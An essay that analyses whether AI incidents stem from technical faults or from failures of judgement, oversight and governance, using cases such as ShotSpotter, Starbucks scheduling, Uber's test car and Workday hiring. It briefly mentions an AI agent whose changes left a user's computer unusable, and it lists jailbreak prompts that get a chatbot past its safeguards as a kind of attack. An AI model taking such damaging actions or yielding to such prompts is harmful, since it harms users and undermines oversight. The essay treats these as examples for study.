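The standard calls such shortcomings "functional insufficiencies". Either the specification is not good enough, or the system does not perform well enough in some conditions. One of its examples is a car that steers itself on the highway while a camera checks that the driver is watching. Somebody gets hurt only if a road condition leads the car to steer wrongly while the driver is not paying attention and another condition prevents the camera from detecting the inattention. The driver's inattention counts as foreseeable misuse, so the manufacturer has to plan for it. The standard excludes deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use.

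ISO concedes that "one could interpret the functional insufficiencies" as systematic faults. The same ambiguity led Avižienis and colleagues to describe a poor specification as a fault. Whether the Tesla in Florida had a fault therefore depends partly on how "fault" is defined. It seems more useful to say that the car met its specification and that the specification was inadequate for the road.

ISO 21448 is good evidence that engineers take harm without malfunction seriously, but weaker evidence that such harm must be a failure of governance. Many of its remedies are technical, such as better sensors and more varied tests. It also requires only the absence of *unreasonable* risk, so some risk remains, and it has a clause on scenarios not yet known to be hazardous. A manufacturer could follow it conscientiously and still sell a car that misreads a rare combination of glare and wet road, and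 a resulting accident might involve neither a malfunction nor a bad decision.

### Telling the three failures apart

A failure of *judgement* occurs when a person uses or relies on a system unreasonably. The test is whether a competent person in the same job, with the same training, time and information, would have acted differently. Suppose the recruiter opens the application of the nurse whom the career-gap screener ranked last, sees fifteen years of excellent experience, and rejects it anyway because of the ranking. A competent recruiter would probably have hesitated. The recruiter would be harder to fault if they had seen only names and scores.

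A failure of *oversight* occurs when someone was responsible for checking the system, but the check could not work or did not. The first question is whether the checker had the information, time and authority to notice the problem and stop it, and the second is whether they did so. A recruiter who has to approve 400 rejections in one morning does not have time to check them properly. Oversight also fails if the recruiter has an afternoon to review ten rejections but approves them without reading them.

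A failure of *governance* occurs when an organisation chooses, authorises or resources a use badly. The organisation is at fault if those who approved the use had a workable alternative and either knew of the danger or could have discovered it with reasonable effort. An employer that bought the screener without asking how it ranked people would be at fault. An employer that assigned nobody to check the rankings probably would be too, since a failed check cannot explain the harm if there was no check.

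A single incident can involve failures of judgement, oversight and governance. Aviation investigators allow for this by sorting causes into four levels: unsafe acts, the preconditions for those acts, unsafe supervision, and organisational influences. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts this approach to AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves. With agents, the software itself may make the last mistake before the harm. In one case the paper cites, an agent with access to a user's machine made changes that left the computer unusable. Nobody misjudged anything at that moment, but someone had earlier decided how much access the agent should have.

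### CSET's six mechanisms of harm

Hoffmann's study for CSET includes both technical and human failure in a single scheme of six mechanisms. The first three are intentional and the other three are unintentional.

| Mechanism | How the harm arises | An example Hoffmann gives |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | A developer builds a system for a harmful purpose | Apps that make fake sexual images of real people |
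| Misuse | A user turns a system to a harmful purpose its developer did not intend | Hateful imitations of celebrities' voices |
| Attack | Someone interferes with a system's behaviour | Prompts that get a chatbot to ignore its safeguards |
| AI failure | The system errs, malfunctions, deteriorates or produces biased output | The Arkansas home care algorithm |
| Failure of human oversight | A person working with the system does not correct it | Doctors who defer to an opioid risk score |
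| Integration harm | A functioning system does not suit its setting | Starbucks' shift scheduling |

One incident can involve several mechanisms. AI failure is also broader than "technical fault", because it includes any error or biased output, even if the model met its accuracy target.

Failures of human oversight have partly psychological causes. Automation bias is the tendency to overestimate how reliable a machine's output is. Anchoring is the tendency to start from the machine's answer and stay close to it. Hoffmann thinks both probably influenced the staff who reviewed cases where a voice-recognition system had flagged people for cheating in an English test. The obvious remedies are unreliable. Some studies have found that explaining a system's output to its users makes these biases worse, and that people who know more about AI can distrust it so much that their decisions become less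 accurate.

A person may notice a problem and still be unable to act on it, as the risk score in the table shows. NarxCare, a tool built on a US prescription database, scores patients for their risk of misusing opioids. Its maker says that the score should inform doctors' decisions, not replace them. But in many states doctors must consult the program before prescribing controlled drugs, and in some the police can see the data without a warrant. A doctor who overrules the score therefore takes a personal risk. Doctors who fear losing their licence follow the score, and some patients with severe pain go without medicine they need.

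Cars with driver assistance have a different problem. Hoffmann explains that the driver is "on the loop", watching a system that acts by itself, whereas a person "in the loop" makes each decision. People are bad at watching passively for long periods. US investigators also found many crashes in which the car had handed back control less than one second before impact, too late for even an attentive driver to do much.

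Integration harm is the mechanism closest to the claim that AI can hurt people while working properly. It occurs when a system causes harm because it was put in a setting it does not suit, even though it functions as intended and nobody means harm, attacks it or misuses it.

### Starbucks' schedules

The New York Times' *Working Anything but 9 to 5* (2014) describes the effect of Starbucks' scheduling software on Jannette Navarro, a barista in San Diego with a four-year-old son. Navarro rarely knew her schedule more than three days before the working week began. One July weekend she was due to finish at 11 p.m. on Friday, then start at 4 a.m. on Saturday and 5 a.m. on Sunday. She put off finishing her degree because she could not commit to classes, and she feared that asking for steadier hours would mean getting fewer hours.

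The software was only one influence on these schedules. The New York Times reported that companies across the industry often paid managers according to how efficiently they staffed their stores. A manager with that incentive would have had reason to keep shifts short and changeable even with a paper rota.

Starbucks responded within days. Marketplace's *Starbucks brews changes to its scheduling algorithm* (2014) reports that the company promised to post working hours a week ahead and make the software more flexible. Quartz's *The rise of robot scheduling is a nightmare for low wage workers* adds that managers would have more say in the schedules. These promises suggest that the company could already have given more notice. They are weaker evidence that the software worked without faults, and an Atlanta barista in TechTarget's *Kronos shift scheduling software a grind for Starbucks worker*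 said that it often produced hours that made no sense.

Unpredictable hours remained a problem at Starbucks. In December 2025 the company agreed to pay $38.9 million to settle a case about its New York stores between 2021 and 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *Starbucks to Pay $39 Million to End NYC Work Schedules Probe* (2025). New York City's *Mayor Adams, DCWP Announce $38 Million Settlement With Starbucks* (2025) reports more than 500,000 violations of the city's scheduling law, including arbitrarily cutting hours and failing to provide predictable schedules. The settlement suggests that the company's staffing decisions deserve at least as much attention as its software, although it is not evidence about the software of 2014.

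### ShotSpotter in Chicago

ShotSpotter is a network of microphones on buildings and lampposts that uses machine learning to recognise and locate gunfire. A person at the company reviews each detection before the police receive an alert. Chicago introduced the system in 12 of its 22 police districts between January 2017 and May 2018.

Topper and Ferrazares (2026), in *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, studied what happened to 911 calls unrelated to gunfire. Districts got the system at different times, so they compared the change in a district that had just received it with the change elsewhere over the same period. For these calls, dispatchers took 22% longer to send an officer, officers arrived 13% later, and the probability of an arrest fell by 9%.

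The delays in responding to 911 calls seem to arise because ShotSpotter alerts take up officers' time. A 2024 draft by Topper and Ferrazares reports about 70 ShotSpotter dispatches a day. Each took around 20 minutes on the scene and usually occupied several officers, which adds up to some 75 hours of police time daily. Chicago gave every alert the same priority as a life-threatening 911 call, and the same officers answered both. The delays were worst on days when fewer officers were on duty, as one would expect if the alerts were using up their time. The draft found no significant change in gun violence to offset the delays. Arrival times were missing for about 45% of the calls, so the finding about dispatch times, which has no such gaps, is more reliable.

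The system did have benefits. The National Institute of Justice's *I Studied ShotSpotter in Chicago and Kansas City* found that police reached gunfire faster with it. The Manhattan Institute's *Thinking Through the ShotSpotter Debate* credits it with leading officers to shell casings and abandoned guns they would otherwise have missed.

Chicago switched the system off in September 2024. The UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* reports that police then responded to the most urgent calls 4.2 minutes faster in areas that had had sensors, about twice the improvement elsewhere. SoundThinking, the system's manufacturer, objects in *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* that this analysis ignores seasonal changes and has no published method. The company has an obvious interest in the matter, but its objections are reasonable, and the study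 of the rollout is better evidence of integration harm.

It is hard to say whether ShotSpotter "worked". Few alerts are demonstrably wrong, according to the Manhattan Institute, but after many of them the police find no evidence that anyone fired a gun. That could mean a false alarm or a real shot that left no trace. A perfect detector would have avoided the false alarms but still given the police a great deal of extra work, because residents report only about 12% of gunfire, by an estimate that Topper and Ferrazares cite. In *The Unexpected Consequences of Automation in Policing*, Joh (2022) similarly argues that critics who concentrate on technical errors overlook how the technology changed what the police did in Chicago.

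### Two questions to ask about a case

Two counterfactual questions help to separate the technical explanation of an incident from the human one:

1. Would a fault-free system, meaning one that met its specification, have prevented the harm?
2. Would a different human or organisational decision have prevented it, if somebody could reasonably have made that decision at the time?

An incident can be both a technical failure and a failure of judgement, oversight or governance. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The automated system had failed to recognise the victim, and the test driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency, had been looking at a phone. A system that recognised people crossing the road would probably have prevented the death, and an attentive driver might have done so too. The US National Transportation Safety Board named the driver's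 conduct as the probable cause, but Dobbe points out that the board also criticised Uber for poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of its drivers and an inadequate safety culture.

| Case | Would a fault-free system have prevented the harm? | Would a different decision have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Home care in Arkansas | Yes, for people whose hours the software miscalculated | Much of it, if officials had investigated the first complaints |
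| Tesla in Florida | No, since its makers did not design it to identify a crossing truck | Probably, if Tesla had restricted its use or the driver had kept watch |
| Uber in Arizona | Probably | Probably |
| Starbucks | Probably not | Yes, at least in part, if the company had required more notice |
| ShotSpotter | Partly, if many alerts were false | Probably, if Chicago had ranked alerts lower or provided more officers |

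A harm usually has several necessary conditions, and removing any one of them would prevent it. Of 100 incidents, for example, better software might have prevented 60 and better decisions 80, because either could have prevented some of them. Evidence that many incidents involve technical failures therefore does not show that few involve bad governance, or the reverse. There can also be incidents that neither would have prevented, as when a car misreads a rare combination of glare and wet road even though its manufacturer took every reasonable precaution.

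### Whether hindsight makes everything a governance failure

An organisation can always prevent an AI incident by not using AI, so without the words "could reasonably have made", the answer to the second question would always be yes. Calling an event a governance failure would then convey no information. The restriction helps, but people apply it after they know the outcome. Dobbe warns that investigators with hindsight look for what an operator did wrong instead of asking what made sense in the circumstances. Investigators can judge a police chief or a company's board just as unfairly.

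It would be harsh, on this evidence, to call Chicago's original decision to use the alerts a failure. The harm to other calls seems obvious once the 75 hours have been counted, but Topper and Ferrazares note that the alerts could have shortened officers' journeys by drawing them towards the places with most crime. The later decisions are harder to defend. The police had the dispatch times all along, and Chicago kept the system for three more years after two reports in 2021, one of them from the city's own inspector general, suggested that the alerts were often unproductive.

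Defenders of the governance view can reply that disasters are seldom as unforeseeable as they look. Kroll and colleagues argue that in the well-known catastrophes, people generally knew of the danger beforehand and did not act. This is a fair reply for Challenger, but it relies on cases that researchers chose because they ended badly. Plenty of organisations must have ignored similar warnings without an accident, and nobody studies those cases. An ignored warning is better evidence of a governance failure if it was specific, reached someone with authority, and would have persuaded a sensible person who did not know the outcome.

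If an event counted as an incident only after somebody had established a failure of judgement, oversight or governance, record-keepers would have to wait for an investigation, just as they would if they required proof of a malfunction. Companies would also have another reason to contest every entry, since each would amount to a finding against them. The governance view is therefore more convincing as an explanation of why incidents happen than as a condition for recording them.

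### Blaming the nearest worker

An organisation that attributes an incident to human judgement often starts with the person closest to it. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", as Kroll and colleagues recount. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator of an automated system absorbs the blame and protects the technology and its makers, even if the operator had little control over what happened.

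One of Elish's examples is the crash of Air France flight 447, which many people blamed primarily on the pilots. Elish traces it to the interaction between the pilots and the automation, for which no certification existed. The autopilot had not malfunctioned in any way covered by its certification, so the malfunction was attributed to the pilot. The prosecution of the Uber test driver for negligent homicide is similar. Uber had given the driver the job of watching a car that mostly drove itself, and research going back to 1983 had found that people in this position become complacent and lose track of what is happening.

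Dobbe explains that operators regularly depart from official procedures for good reasons, such as lacking time or understanding the work better than the designers did. After an accident, an investigator can easily present almost any of these departures as an error.

This is a strong objection to treating incidents as failures of judgement alone. It is much weaker against the wider view that includes oversight and governance, which the people who raise the objection also support. They would examine the organisation first, and ask whether the worker had the means to do better before deciding that they should have. By that test, neither the doctors using NarxCare nor a driver with less than a second to react would be at fault. The Uber driver is a harder case, because the company's poor supervision made the lapse more likely but did not force the driver to look at a phone.

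Responsibility can also be spread across so many people that nobody has any. Dobbe recommends a "just culture", an idea from the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, in which an organisation settles in advance how it will judge risky acts, who will judge them, and how people can appeal. Workers can then report problems without expecting punishment, while remaining accountable under rules they know.

### What people mean when they blame the AI

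Sometimes people blame the machine instead. The Atlanta barista told TechTarget that managers answered complaints about the schedule with "That is what the computer does". Scholars have generally regarded this as scapegoating, because a program can't be morally responsible and blaming it shields the people who chose it. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, agree that AI cannot be responsible, but argue that the public's complaints about it still contain useful information. They distinguish three kinds:

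- *Ignorance*: people say that they do not understand how the system reached its result, which suggests that its makers or deployers have explained too little.
- *Diminished control*: people say that the system overruled them or left them unable to intervene, which suggests that the organisation has taken too much authority away from humans.
- *Condemnation*: people say that the system did something that should never be allowed, which suggests a breach of shared moral or safety standards.

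The main case is a lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth. Families allege that an algorithm called nH Predict denied elderly patients care that doctors had approved, and that the company knew of its 90% error rate but counted on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that human reviewers made every decision, using the tool only as a guide. If the families are right, the answer to both counterfactual questions is probably yes, since a more accurate tool or an honest response to its errors would have helped. If the company is right, the next question is how often its reviewers disagreed with the tool.

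The barista's complaint fits the second kind, and Starbucks's subsequent promise to give managers more say over the schedules fits the diagnosis. But the managers may have had more discretion than they admitted and used the computer as an excuse, and the complaint would have been the same. Killoran and Park build their categories on earlier empirical work, but their article is an opinion piece and does not test whether the kind of blame predicts the kind of failure. Complaints are therefore a reason to investigate, but they are not enough to show what went wrong.

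## The view that most AI incidents are technical failures

Complaints and hindsight are both poor guides to the cause of an incident, which is a good reason to look at the software first. Engineers can test for a suspected software fault repeatedly, but they can't rerun an employer's decision to buy the software. For example, an engineer who suspects that a résumé screener loses two-column files can upload one to see whether it disappears, then repeat the test after the patch.

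Diagnosing an incident as a technical failure also tends to suggest how to fix it. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, estimate that until July 2025 ChatGPT's default model responded badly in about 60% of conversations in which people sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. OpenAI released a new model in August and updated it in October, and the estimate for the last three months of the year is about 8%. This improvement did not require schools, hospitals or families to change their procedures. The figures need some caution because OpenAI graded its own models on conversations it considered challenging, but a fall of that size is hard to dismiss.

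Outsiders can find technical failures too. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites an independent audit that published gaps in the error rates of commercial AI systems. The providers then narrowed those gaps. Such an audit requires access to the product, but not to records of internal meetings.

It is also fairly clear who should make such repairs, since the developer is normally responsible for fixing a defect in a model. A finding of "governance failure" can be much vaguer. An investigator who concludes that a hospital governed a diagnostic tool inadequately has not told anyone what to change, so the hospital may set up a committee while the tool continues to miss the same tumours.

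That complaint is fair when the phrase is used loosely, but less so when a finding names a workable alternative. "Give gunshot alerts a lower priority than urgent 911 calls" is as definite an instruction as any patch. Trained models can also be harder to repair than a file reader. Hoffmann notes that some known security weaknesses in AI models may have no effective patch, and that a patch can create new problems. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), a study of incidents involving privacy and ethics, found five cases in which false information or bad behaviour returned after developers tried to remove it from a model.

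### Products that do not work

Raji, Kumar, Horowitz and Selbst (2022) argue in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* that deployed AI systems often do not work. They say scholars, journalists and policymakers tend to skip this problem and go straight to asking whether a system is ethical.

Suppose a city debates whether its police should use software that predicts who will commit a crime. One side worries about privacy, the other promises an ethics board, and both assume that the software can predict crime. This assumption helps the vendor, because a promise to use a product responsibly is easy to make, whereas evidence that it works may be expensive to produce or may not exist. Talk of misuse also helps the vendor, because a "misused" product sounds like one that would otherwise have been fine. Raji and colleagues want people to establish first whether the product works, partly because ordinary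 consumer protection and product liability law already covers products that don't.

They sort failures of functionality into four groups. The examples in the table are not theirs.

| Kind of failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible task | The prediction makes no sense in principle, or nobody can get the data it would need | Software that claims to detect honesty from a photograph of a face |
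| Engineering failure | The design is bad, the implementation contains mistakes, or safety features are missing | The Arkansas home care algorithm, which mishandled diabetes |
| Failure after deployment | The system meets unfamiliar conditions, an attacker, or people who interact with it in unexpected ways | A screener built for office jobs that an employer uses to hire nurses |
| Communication failure | The maker invents, exaggerates or misdescribes what the product can do | An advertisement that gives a screener's overall accuracy and omits its errors for people with career gaps |

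Only the engineering failures consist mainly of technical faults. Software meant to judge honesty from faces may contain no bugs, but people still decided to sell and buy it. If the buyer could have discovered that it was useless, the purchase was also a failure of governance. Publishing a misleading advertisement is a decision too. The argument therefore supports the technical view only if "technical failure" means that a product was unfit for its job. Under that definition, the technical and governance explanations often describe the same event.

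Raji and colleagues are still right that the claim that a system "worked as designed" needs evidence, which often nobody has. People who study harm without malfunction can easily miss this. Even the Starbucks scheduling software may have worked less well than Hoffmann assumes, if the Atlanta barista was right about it. Recording a harm as the result of an unsuitable setting before anyone has tested the product gives the vendor the benefit of the doubt.

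### What the incident records count

People were listing AI failures before the AI Incident Database opened in 2020. In *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) published a timeline of sixteen failures, from a 1959 general problem solver that could not solve real problems to a chatbot that became abusive in 2016. They left out hacking and other deliberate causes, and kept only the first failure of each kind. The entries include a champion-level Go program that lost a game and the fatal Tesla crash in Florida, which was arguably not a malfunction.

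The timeline includes only technical failures, so it cannot show that most AI incidents are technical failures. It reports an exponential trend, but ten of its sixteen entries date from 2015 and 2016, when newspapers were also writing much more about AI. It also makes one prediction relevant to the résumé screener, that employee screening software would be systematically biased and so hire low performers.

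Hoffmann's study for CSET provides better evidence for the technical view. Hoffmann derived six mechanisms of harm from more than 200 incidents that CSET had already examined in depth. CSET had not chosen those incidents at random, and the AI Incident Database had since grown by over half, so Hoffmann classified a new random sample of 200 entries to check whether the mechanisms still fitted. AI failure played a part in 89 of them (44.5%), making it by far the most common mechanism. Given the sample size, the share in the whole database is probably between 38% and 51%.

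AI failure probably played a part in a larger share of accidents than of the whole sample, because the sample includes 48 incidents of misuse or harm by design, which are deliberate. If AI failure played no part in those 48, it played a part in 89 of the remaining 152, or 59%. Removing the other deliberate cases would probably raise the figure further.

But the 89 include incidents that people also helped cause. Hoffmann's examples of AI failure include at least eleven entries about wrongful arrests after faulty face recognition, and in each one an officer also had to decide that the match was good enough for an arrest.

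Hoffmann's conclusion also depends heavily on counting biased output as AI failure. One of the main examples is COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly labelled black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white defendants. This is a technical fault only if the program departed from its specification, even though most people would call it a defect. A specification that requires overall accuracy may not include equal error rates. The same doubt applies to a screener that ranks people by career gaps.

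Hoffmann's total of 89 combines bias with errors and malfunctions. If a quarter of the 89 were cases of bias in systems that met their specification, the technical share would fall from 44.5% to about 33%. If half were, it would fall to about 22%. Hoffmann also writes that the result suggests people keep deploying AI for purposes it cannot yet reliably serve, which is a criticism of their decisions as much as of the software.

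### A sample with the opposite result

*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* links far more AI incidents to organisational and human causes than to technical ones. Two researchers coded the causes of 202 incidents, drawn from 2023 and 2024 reports labelled "privacy" or "ethics" in the AIAAIC repository, and could assign more than one cause to each. They found organisational causes in 117 incidents (58%), human causes in 69 (34%) and technical causes in 25 (12%), even though the technical category included bias. They also found 10 incidents (5%) in which developers had programmed objectionable functions, such as software for spying on employees, and 8 (4%) with governmental causes.

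How the researchers chose their incidents probably explains much of this. When a company trains a model on its customers' photographs without asking them, the cause is almost certainly organisational, because the software may be doing exactly what the company wanted. Lack of consent or transparency was the most prominent organisational cause. The sample also included controversies and possible future risks, and the researchers found concrete harm in only 90 of the 202 cases.

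Its "human causes" also cover more than failures of judgement. The category includes people who trusted AI too much, such as the shop staff who relied on a face-recognition system to accuse a woman of theft, although she had shown them three forms of photo identification. It also includes malicious users, employees who stole data, and public distrust of AI. For example, opposition from more than 56,000 parents delayed the introduction of AI textbooks in South Korea, which was not a case of users misjudging an AI system.

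The study found AI developers and their partners responsible for more incidents than any other group, so "organisational" does not imply that the deployer was at fault. The study's result is therefore compatible with Raji and colleagues' complaint about vendors, although it counts against the idea that most incidents come from software defects.

### Nine thousand incidents

Allmendinger and colleagues assembled a much larger collection by combining the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor. They dropped OECD entries in which no harm had occurred or AI had played no part, then merged reports of the same event, which left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. They kept reports separate when in doubt, so some duplicates probably remain.

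A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, labelled every incident and quoted the sources for each label. A person also labelled 100 of the incidents, and the two agreed closely. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.92 out of a maximum of 1.

Coders assigned each incident one main type of risk. Malicious actors and misuse accounted for 43% of incidents, and "AI system safety, failures, and limitations" for 13%. These shares are limited because an incident can have more than one cause. If the police arrest the wrong person after a false match, the coder has to choose between a failed classifier and excessive reliance on it, and the totals leave out the other cause.

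Another label records whether harm came from a use within the system's intended purpose or from misuse. Under the codebook, coders are to base this label on the use that led to the harm, "not on whether the system worked". For example, an employer who ranks applicants with a résumé screener is using it within its purpose, whether the screener has a bug or relies on a bad proxy for ability. Using a voice-cloning tool for fraud is misuse even if the tool works perfectly.

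This is a sensible way to classify incidents, because researchers can usually apply it without access to the system's code. However, it can't show whether most incidents are technical failures, because "within purpose" covers errors, bias and poor design as well as harm from systems that work. Allmendinger and colleagues base their published results on types of risk instead.

The technical share in those results changes with the sample of incidents. For 1,901 of the incidents, the researchers found that at least one company that had provided or deployed the system had made filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission both before and after the event. In this subset, system safety rises from 13% to 30% of incidents. Misuse falls from 43% to 8%, largely because many misuse incidents involve no identifiable company.

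| Incidents | How researchers selected them | What counts as technical | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 from the AI Incident Database | At random | Errors, malfunctions, deterioration and biased output | 44.5% |
| 202 from AIAAIC | Privacy or ethics label | Errors, limitations and bias in the AI | 12% |
| 9,001 from three databases | Recorded harm involving AI | System safety as the main type of risk | 13% |
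| 1,901 of the 9,001 | A company involved had SEC filings before and after | System safety as the main type of risk | 30% |

Whether technical failures make up most of the 1,901 incidents depends on the definition. Allmendinger and colleagues classify about 42% as system failures, a group they base on work by Raji and colleagues and which includes false information and attacks on AI systems. In 58% of the same incidents, the harm first arose in the system's own outputs or behaviour, including biased output. Either figure is a defensible estimate of the share of technical failures.

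### Why these shares are not rates

None of these figures measures how often AI harms people. Mengesha and colleagues explain that a count of incidents combines exposure *E* (the number of opportunities for harm), the harm per exposure *h* and the probability *r* that a harm gets into the record. The expected number of recorded incidents is *E* × *h* × *r*, so it doubles if any one of them doubles.

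Mengesha and colleagues' case study of chatbots and self-harm shows how misleading a count of incidents can be. They found two matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and twelve for 2025. They also estimated that people in the United States sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm in about 4 million chatbot conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. By their estimate, the chatbot encouraged the person or failed to discourage them in about 2.4 million of the 2024 conversations and 4 million of the 2025 ones. Total harm therefore rose, but the proportion of conversations that went badly fell from 60% to about 33%. These are rough estimates that apply OpenAI's figures to every chatbot. After allowing for the uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues put the probability that use had grown while harm per use had fallen at only 59%.

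Comparing causes within one database avoids some of these problems, but only if every kind of incident is equally likely to be recorded. Hoffmann's sample had 89 incidents with an AI failure and 111 without, or odds of about 0.8 to 1. If an AI failure makes an incident twice as likely to enter the database, the true odds would be 0.4 to 1, and AI failure would play a part in about 29% of incidents. If it makes an incident half as likely to enter, the true share would be about 62%. Nobody has measured which is closer to the truth.

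Incident databases may over-represent technical failures. Mengesha and colleagues explain that a harm enters a database only if someone detects it, attributes it to AI, records it and reports it, and the report is then picked up and found to fit the database. Attribution probably favours technical failures, because a visible malfunction is easy to blame on AI. A chatbot's shocking answer may make the news the same day, whereas a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes may run for years before anyone notices the pattern. Hoffmann similarly suspects that the AI Incident Database under-represents integration harm, which working systems cause in unsuitable settings, compared with eye-catching misuse. A few people's habits also affect what that database contains, since 123 named contributors supplied 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions.

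Incident databases also miss many small technical failures, because a company that finds a bug and fixes it quickly has little reason to tell a journalist. These omissions lower the recorded share of technical failures, so the databases may not exaggerate that share overall.

Incident databases that rely on news reports almost certainly understate the part that governance played in the incidents they contain. A reporter can show readers a chatbot's false answer, but usually needs internal documents to find out who approved the chatbot, what warnings they had received and which alternatives they rejected. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* acknowledges that its own sample under-represents causes inside organisations for this reason, yet it still found organisational causes in most incidents.

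Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 matched incidents (1.7%) in their SEC filings. This is not evidence of concealment, because a company need only disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important. But the filings are among the few public records of AI risk that companies must produce, and companies disclose less where governance matters most, in decisions about where and how to use a system. Companies that had only deployed the system, and so had made those decisions, had already disclosed the relevant type of risk in 24% of cases, compared with 58% for companies that had supplied it.

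If an entry describes an error but no bad decision, the most likely explanation may be that nobody outside the company could see the decision.

### What would settle the question

Researchers would need to start from uses of AI instead of news about it. They might take every hospital that used a certain kind of diagnostic tool in a given year, including those where nothing seemed to go wrong, and look for harm in patients' records. For each harm, they would need the tool's specification and test results, its output in that case, and any record of who approved its use and what they knew. They would also need to know how many patients the tool assessed and how often doctors overruled it.

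One group of investigators could judge whether a fault-free system would have prevented the harm in each incident. A second group, without seeing the first group's answers, could judge whether a reasonable decision would have prevented it. The technical view would be right if most of the harms could have been prevented only by a fault-free system. If either remedy would have worked in most cases, both sides would be counting the same incidents as support, and it would make more sense to compare the cost and reliability of the remedies.

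Hoffmann recommends mandatory reporting, partly to gather detailed information about the AI system involved in each incident. That would help, but the reports would also have to cover the decision to deploy the system. Otherwise, the record would be full of technical causes.

Changing either the technology or how people use it, but not both, would also help separate their effects. Undesirable answers became rarer after OpenAI updated ChatGPT's model, and the organisations around the users had not changed, so the improvement was probably technical. The opposite test would keep the software the same and change how people use it. Chicago could have run such a test by lowering the priority of ShotSpotter's alerts in some districts while leaving the microphones on, but it switched the whole system off.

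## Hiring tools and what "working as designed" leaves out

Chicago never separated the effect of its microphones from the effect of its dispatch rules. In hiring, it is sometimes easier to distinguish the effect of the software from that of the decisions around it. In the simplest case, the software only followed a rule that someone had entered.

### A rule that ran as written

iTutorGroup hired thousands of people in the United States each year to teach online from home. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces US laws against discrimination at work. In a lawsuit against the company, the EEOC (2022) alleged that iTutorGroup had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, and that it had turned away more than 200 qualified applicants because of their age. ArentFox Schiff's *EEOC Brings First of Its Kind Enforcement Action*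 describes how one of them, Wendy Pincus, came to suspect this. After a rejection she applied again with a more recent date of birth and the same details otherwise, and the company invited her to an interview.

iTutorGroup denied wrongdoing, according to Greenberg Traurig's *EEOC Secures First Workplace Artificial Intelligence Settlement*, and agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000. The settlement means that no court decided whether the allegations were true. If they were, the software met its specification every time it rejected somebody, and only a bug could have got an older applicant through.

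Pincus had in effect tested an invariant, since changing the date of birth should not have changed the result, and she did not need access to the code. But the method works only if somebody thinks of it and the decision depends on a detthat an applicant can change while leaving the rest of the application the same.

The case clearly shows that software can work as designed and still harm people, but it is a less clear example of an AI incident. Seyfarth's *EEOC's Settlement Challenging Simple Algorithm Provides Warning for Employers Using Artificial Intelligence* (2023) points out that the EEOC's complaint never mentioned AI, and that rejecting people by date of birth doesn't require it. Editors at the AI Incident Database have to identify an AI system, so they might leave the case out, whereas AIAAIC also covers algorithms and automation. The harm was also hardly unintended, since an employer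 that sets an age limit means to exclude the people above it. A definition restricted to unintended outcomes would therefore omit the case even if the software had been AI.

### A model that learned from past hiring

Amazon's résumé model is closer to the disputed kind of case, because a model can disfavour women without anybody writing a rule against them. Amazon built the model for internal use, and it learned from past hiring patterns. In 2018 the press reported that it had discriminated against female applicants and that Amazon had abandoned it. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) credits the episode with eventually prompting widespread interest in preventing such harms.

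A model can pick up such a pattern without seeing an applicant's sex. If a company's recruiters have interviewed few women, a model trained to predict their choices may mark down applicants who mention a women's college. This makes its predictions more accurate, because the recruiters did reject such applicants.

As with COMPAS, whether such a model has a technical fault depends on its specification. If Amazon specified only that the model should match past decisions, the model may have done so accurately and still failed at its purpose, which was presumably to find good staff.

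A biased model also has to affect somebody to cause an incident. If recruiters never acted on its ratings, Atherton and McGregor's guide would normally exclude the bias as a model error that did not get beyond testing.

### Mobley v. Workday

The most important current dispute concerns software that many employers share. Workday sells personnel software to more than 11,500 organisations, and some of them use its AI features to sort job applicants. Derek Mobley sued the company in February 2023, alleging that its recommendation system discriminated by race, age and disability. Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* describes him as a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression. Four other plaintiffs over 40 joined him. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025),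 they allege that they applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and were almost always rejected.

These are mainly claims of *disparate impact*, in which a practice neutral on its face falls more heavily on one group. Plaintiffs have not traditionally had to prove that anyone meant to discriminate, but they need a defendant whom the law covers, and US employment law is aimed mostly at employers. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) notes that Mobley does not allege that Workday was his employer or would have been. His lawyers argue that Workday acted as the employers' agent because the employers had given it part of the work of choosing staff.

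In 2024 the court allowed this theory to proceed, with the EEOC's support. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) explains that the court did so partly to avoid loopholes in liability. The loophole would be large because a single employer may reject too few people for a pattern to show, and a rejected applicant can hardly sue hundreds of employers. The ruling means that a vendor can be an agent, but it does not establish that Workday was one.

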